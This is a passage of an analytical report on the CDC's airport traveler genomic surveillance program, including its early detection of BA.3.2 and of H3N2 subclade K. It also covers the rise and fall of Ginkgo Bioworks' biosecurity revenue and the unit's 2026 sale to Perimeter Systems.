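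BA.3.2 kept spreading after March but did not become dominant. It made up about 20% of sequences worldwide in April and May, according to *Antigenic characterization of SARS-CoV-2 variants BA.3.2.1 and BA.3.2.2 in three animal models*. In the United States, its share rose from 0.55% over the winter to about 8% in the four weeks to June 6. The June estimate, from Winn, Anglin and colleagues (2026) in *Respiratory Virus Activity*, is based on so few samples that the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 17%. In July, WHO (2026) judged that BA.3.2 posed no more risk than other circulating variants. Laboratory studies suggest that its spread was limited partly because it attaches poorly to human cells, although it evades antibodies well.

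By December 2026, the most common US variant was PJ.2.1, nicknamed Perijove, according to KIRO 7's *What to know about the new ‘Perijove’ Covid variant* (2026). It descends from JN.1, not BA.3.2, as the WHO's *Risk Evaluation for SARS-CoV-2 Variant Under Monitoring* explains.

### More pathogens and more airports

In October 2023, the partners expanded the program to cover more than 30 viruses and bacteria. Testing that November and December found influenza A and B, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) and *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Airports in Miami and Chicago joined in 2024, bringing the total to nine. According to Ginkgo Bioworks' *CDC Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance Program Expands to Miami and Chicago*, the added funding was enough to double the CDC's investment.

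By August 2024, the program had tested more than 600,000 travelers. CDC (2026) announced on January 30 that the program had passed one million travelers and 2,600 aircraft wastewater samples. *US Air Travel Biosurveillance Program Surpasses 1 Million Participants* (2026) lists nine airports: Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, Miami, Newark, JFK, San Francisco, Seattle and Washington Dulles. Atlanta, one of the original four, was no longer included. The program continued after Ginkgo's ownership of the biosecurity business ended, and the CDC was still updating its weekly data in November 2026.

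### What an early detection is worth

The program's one million volunteers are a small and unusual sample of travelers. More than 100 million international travelers pass through US airports each year, and the program has swabbed roughly 0.2% of them annually. In the first winter, 99.4% of participants said they had been vaccinated. The swabs are therefore a poor guide to how common an infection is among travelers in general. These limits matter less for spotting a new variant, since one good sequence is enough to prove that it has arrived, but failing to find a variant is weak evidence that it is absent.

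Most of the published evaluations come from the partners. Friedman worked for the CDC, Morfino for Ginkgo and Ernst for XWELL, and many of Appiah's co-authors held stock in Ginkgo or XpresSpa Group. The sequences are public, so others can check the dates of individual detections, but the overall record is harder to judge from reports of successes. A fairer test would be to check whether the airport program was the first to find each variant that later became common. Friedman et al., Appiah et al. and Bart et al. also do not weigh the detections against the program's cost.

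Foote and colleagues come closest to an outside view of the CDC program, though they were evaluating California's rival design. They criticize the CDC's pooled approach because infected travelers never get a result and local health departments cannot respond to individual cases. Returning results might also attract more volunteers, but it would require a way to contact participants, who are now anonymous.

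The lead times also depend on how much sequencing is done elsewhere. Bart and colleagues noted that submissions to sequence databases had fallen by 95% between January 2022 and their report in October 2023. From December 2025 to early February 2026, the CDC's national surveillance had only 2,579 sequences from the whole country, and BA.3.2 made up 0.19% of them. Part of the program's five-month lead over patient samples therefore exists because so few patients' viruses were being sequenced. That makes the airport samples more useful, but it does not mean the program has become faster. Heather Reese, who leads it at the CDC, told ASTHO (2026), the association of state health officials, that sequences still took about a week and a half.

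Reese's best example of a detection that led to action was influenza. In summer 2025, the program reported the world's first two sequences of H3N2 subclade K, a substantially changed form of the virus, seven days before the next public sequence. Reese said this alerted the CDC to watch for domestic cases and allowed it to prepare health departments and doctors before the US flu season. Laboratories also got virus samples sooner, which they could use to check tests, treatments and vaccines. Since other countries' sequences followed within a week, the samples may have been more useful than the early warning.

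The benefit of detecting BA.3.2 at the airport was mostly scientific. The CDC grew the virus from the San Francisco swab, studied it and deposited data for other researchers. A laboratory study found that antibodies from the 2025–26 vaccine neutralized BA.3.2 less well than any of the six other variants tested. The 2026–27 vaccines nevertheless target XFG, a descendant of JN.1, which was a defensible choice because nearly all the other common variants also descended from JN.1. It is hard to identify a vaccine, treatment or travel decision that depended on the airport detection.

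## From testing revenue to a biosecurity business, and its sale in 2026

The airport program outlasted school testing but never replaced the revenue from it. Ginkgo's biosecurity revenue peaked at $334 million in 2022 and fell to $53 million in 2024, the first full year without school testing. The table shows it alongside revenue from cell engineering, Ginkgo's original business. The figures come from the company's yearly results, with 2020 and 2021 from Ginkgo Bioworks (2022), 2022 from Ginkgo Bioworks (2023), and later years from Ginkgo Bioworks (2026). Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of the tests and services, before research and overhead.

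| Year | Biosecurity revenue ($ million) | Biosecurity gross profit ($ million) | Gross profit as a share of revenue | Cell-engineering revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17 | 2 | 10% | 59 |
| 2021 | 201 | 71 | 35% | 113 |
| 2022 | 334 | 130 | 39% | 144 |
| 2023 | 108 | 54 | 50% | 144 |
| 2024 | 53 | 15 | 27% | 174 |
| 2025 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 133 |

Ginkgo's own announcement gives a margin of 23% for 2025. It uses the company's internal segment costs, which leave out items such as depreciation.

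### The rise and fall of testing income

In 2021 and 2022, Ginkgo earned more from testing than from engineering cells. Biosecurity made up 64% of the company's revenue in 2021 and 70% in 2022. Management had forecast biosecurity revenue of $110 million for 2021 and at least $160 million for 2022, and the company took in roughly twice as much in both years.

Biosecurity revenue fell as quickly as it had risen, from $114 million in the last quarter of 2021 to $45 million in the same quarter of 2022 and $8 million in that of 2023. Ginkgo attributed the drop to the expected decline in school testing. Cell engineering revenue did not make up for the loss. It was flat in 2023, and about $45 million of the $174 million reported for 2024 was money that customers had paid earlier, which Ginkgo could count as revenue once their agreements ended.

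The 50% margin in 2023 depended heavily on test kits, so it is weak evidence of a healthier business. Ginkgo sold $29 million of kits that year at a gross margin of 74%, but none in the last quarter, when it sold only services and the margin was 15%.

### Did testing pay for the biosecurity business?

Biosecurity's gross profit of $201 million over 2021 and 2022 could have covered its operating losses from 2023 to 2025, which came to about $53 million. But gross profit also has to cover the unit's own managers, sales staff and research, which cost $57 million in 2023, slightly more than that year's gross profit. If they cost about the same in 2022, Ginkgo would have had a little over $70 million left from that year, its best in testing.

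Ginkgo had a much larger source of money than testing. In September 2021 it went public by merging with Soaring Eagle Acquisition Corp., a listed company set up to raise money and merge with a private one. Soaring Eagle's shareholders could ask for their money back before the merger, and they withdrew $867 million, but Ginkgo still received about $1.51 billion after costs. That was seven and a half times the gross profit from two years of testing. Ginkgo still had $1.3 billion in cash at the end of 2022, so it could have funded a biosecurity business of this size without the money from testing.

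Testing income slowed Ginkgo's use of cash, but the company's operations still consumed about $250 million a year in 2021 and 2022. In the last quarter of 2021, a gross profit of $48 million from biosecurity brought the whole company to a profit of $1 million on its preferred measure, adjusted EBITDA. That measure excludes interest, taxes, depreciation and, in Ginkgo's version, stock-based pay, which came to $1.7 billion that quarter.

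Testing probably contributed more through the knowledge and contacts people gained. McKnight, who ran the school program, went on to lead the biosecurity business and continued to lead it after the sale. The airport program reused much of the method from the schools and gave Ginkgo a federal customer that stayed after the schools left. Early in 2022, Ginkgo also bought Project Beacon, another provider in Massachusetts's school program.

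The laboratory network is harder to value. Without school testing, Ginkgo had few swabs to send to it. In its annual report for 2025, Ginkgo Bioworks still listed its laboratory, logistical and local relationships as an asset for the next large emergency. They may be, but such relationships weaken without use, and customers were paying little to keep them ready. The software for returning results to schools was even less useful in the airport program, which does not tell volunteers their results.

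### Work abroad and on other pathogens

By March 2023, Ginkgo Bioworks listed partnerships in Australia, Botswana, Qatar, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. It also had agreements with the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention and with African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that helps governments prepare for disasters. A year later, Ginkgo Bioworks (2024) counted 14 countries and 10 airports. That count included pilots and memoranda of understanding as well as running programs. A memorandum of understanding usually records an intention to work together without committing anyone to pay.

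In one of the more ambitious projects, Ginkgo planned a center in Doha with the Qatar Free Zones Authority and the investor Doha Venture Capital. Staff there would analyze samples and data from the wider network. Ginkgo intended the center to be the first of several. Illumina, which had helped finance the sequencing laboratory in 2020, joined Ginkgo in offering countries the means to do more of this work locally.

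Ginkgo also dropped the Concentric name. It still used the name in results published in February 2024, but some time after that the unit became Ginkgo Biosecurity. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Building a Global Bioradar System with Ginkgo Biosecurity* described a worldwide network of collection points as a "bioradar" and addressed national security officials. The Concentric name, by contrast, had come from the overlapping communities of schools and workplaces.

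By 2025 the business sold two main services, Canopy and Horizon. Through Canopy, Ginkgo designed and ran sampling programs at places such as airports and border checkpoints, arranged the laboratory work and delivered the genetic data. Horizon was software that combined those data with public reports and other sources. Its users could ask where an outbreak had started, how it might spread, whether existing treatments would work, and whether there were signs of deliberate misuse.

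Beyond COVID-19, Ginkgo worked on outbreaks of H5N1 avian influenza and mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash. For H5N1, it offered to sequence virus from milk. Dairies already pool and sample milk for food safety, so farmers had nothing extra to do. For mpox, Ginkgo developed a PCR test that distinguishes the virus's two main branches, clade I and clade II. Ginkgo Biosecurity's *Your Innovation Partner* describes both projects but does not give the number of tests or what customers paid.

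The same page gives a total of more than 15.3 million samples, of which Ginkgo had sequenced about 97,000, or 0.6%. More than 7.2 million of the samples date from before the end of March 2022, when school testing was near its height. The CDC's airport program took more than four years to reach a million volunteers. Most of the 15.3 million samples were therefore probably COVID-19 tests for schools and other groups. They are good evidence that Ginkgo could organize testing on a large scale, but weak evidence about demand for the newer services.

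### One-time income or a lasting business?

The accounts support a skeptical view of the business. About 71% of biosecurity's revenue from 2020 to 2025 came in two years, when the federal government was giving states billions of dollars to test schoolchildren. Most of the revenue disappeared once schools stopped testing. The remaining customers were mainly governments, which can easily put off paying for surveillance when there is no outbreak. Management called biosecurity "an uncertain business" in both its 2022 and 2023 forecasts, and the company's annual report for 2025 listed doubtful demand for monitoring programs among the risks to investors.

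Kelly answered in March 2023 that Ginkgo was building a base of recurring revenue from surveillance and foreign partnerships, and that any further COVID-19 testing would add to it. In its annual report, the company argued that governments should pay continuously for systems that look for harmful organisms, just as businesses do for cybersecurity software that looks for harmful code. Ginkgo also expected each new collection point to make the network cheaper to run and its data more useful.

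For 2023, Ginkgo forecast at least $100 million in biosecurity revenue, with nearly half coming from newer, more recurring work. Revenue reached $108 million, but Ginkgo did not say how much of it was recurring. The last quarter gives a rough idea, because kit sales had ended and little school testing remained. Revenue that quarter was $7.8 million, or about $31 million a year, well short of the nearly $50 million that the forecast implied.

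Revenue in 2024 was better than a single weak quarter had suggested. Ginkgo forecast at least $50 million, about what customers had already signed up for, and reported $53 million. The recurring business had reached the size management had described, a year late. Revenue then fell by 30% in 2025, and the last quarter brought in $7 million, a little less than the same quarter of 2023.

The predicted savings did not appear either. Direct costs rose from 73% of revenue in 2024 to 84% in 2025. Because revenue was falling, this doesn't disprove the argument that scale would bring savings, but investors had no evidence for it yet. The segment's operating loss did shrink, from $31 million in 2024 to $19 million in 2025, because Ginkgo cut the unit's administrative costs by $17 million.

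### The sale

On February 26, 2026, Ginkgo agreed to sell the business for shares in the buyer, which Ginkgo Bioworks' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) names as Tower Biosecurity, Inc. Ginkgo would receive no cash, only about 20% of the buyer's stock, counting shares that the buyer might still issue, for instance to employees. The sale closed on April 3, and four days later the business launched as Perimeter Systems with $60 million from new investors.

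If the $60 million bought all of the remaining 80% and all shares had the same value, the whole company, including the new cash, would be worth $75 million and Ginkgo's stake $15 million. Both figures would be higher if the investors received less than 80% because managers and employees also got shares. But new investors often get shares with extra rights, which would make Ginkgo's shares worth less. This estimate is rough and could be well off, but it suggests a modest price for a business that had taken in $334 million four years earlier.

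Kelly gave two reasons for selling. Private investors had become more interested in defense technology, so an independent company could raise more money than Ginkgo was willing to spend on the business. Ginkgo also wanted to put its cash into autonomous laboratories, in which software and robots take an experiment from design to data without a scientist at the bench. It was expanding its laboratory in Boston and building similar systems for customers. One contract, with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, was worth up to $47 million over four years.

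Ginkgo's finances made the choice more pressing. The company used up $171 million in 2025 and ended the year with $423 million in cash and securities. The biosecurity unit's $19 million operating loss accounted for only a small part of the $171 million, so selling the unit could not fix Ginkgo's finances by itself. But expanding it would have taken money that Ginkgo had already decided to spend elsewhere. When Ginkgo announced the sale, it called biosecurity "non-core". Three years earlier, it had described itself as a platform for "cell programming and biosecurity".

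### What passed to Perimeter

The agreement transferred all of the subsidiary Ginkgo Biosecurity, LLC, which held nearly everything in the segment. The filing does not list individual contracts, but the CDC airport work was part of that business and was transferred with it. XWELL (2026), XpresCheck's parent company, described the airport program that February as part of a "Biothreat Radar Detection System", and Perimeter now sells its surveillance under the name Biothreat Radar.

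The airport program gave the new owners some stability, though perhaps less than its length suggests. According to XWELL, the program received a three-year extension in March 2025. At the end of that year, XWELL reported that only $1.85 million was still committed under its contract with Ginkgo. That figure covers only XWELL's share of the work, but it suggests that customers were committing money in small installments and that a multi-year extension did not guarantee years of income.

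McKnight became Perimeter's chief executive. Warren Kanders's investment firm, Kanders & Company, led the $60 million investment, and its law firm, Crowell & Moring (2026), says Kanders acquired the business. The other investors were SCS Financial, Goldcrest Capital, Four Cities Capital and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. In its launch announcement, Perimeter (2026) reported active programs for US agencies and in more than 10 countries, at sites including airports, conflict zones and city wastewater systems. It said biological risks were growing for reasons including the combination of AI and biotechnology, the spread of high-security laboratories and rivalry between countries.

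Much of what Perimeter offers comes from Ginkgo. MTEC's company listing *Perimeter Knightworks* describes BioThreat Radar as a system built on Canopy and puts the number of employees at 51 to 250. The proposed sampling locations include military sites, farms and hospitals as well as airports.

The clearest attempt so far to find customers outside government is a program for hospitals. In August 2026, Perimeter and a company called Culturewell announced that they would jointly monitor hospitals for germs that patients might catch there (Perimeter, 2026). Culturewell tracks how germs move through hospital buildings and is compiling a long-term record of them. A hospital has a more direct reason to pay than a government watching for a distant threat, because an infection caught on its wards harms its own patients and raises its costs. The announcement does not show that any hospital has bought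 the service or that it prevents infections.

A 2026 Exiger podcast, *The Defense Tech Unicorn Tracking Biological Threats*, described Perimeter as a "unicorn", a private company worth at least $1 billion. At that value, the $60 million raised at launch would have bought only 6% of the company, which is hard to reconcile with Kanders having acquired the business. Perimeter may have grown since, but as a private company it does not have to publish its accounts. The last public revenue figure for the business is the $37 million that Ginkgo reported for 2025.
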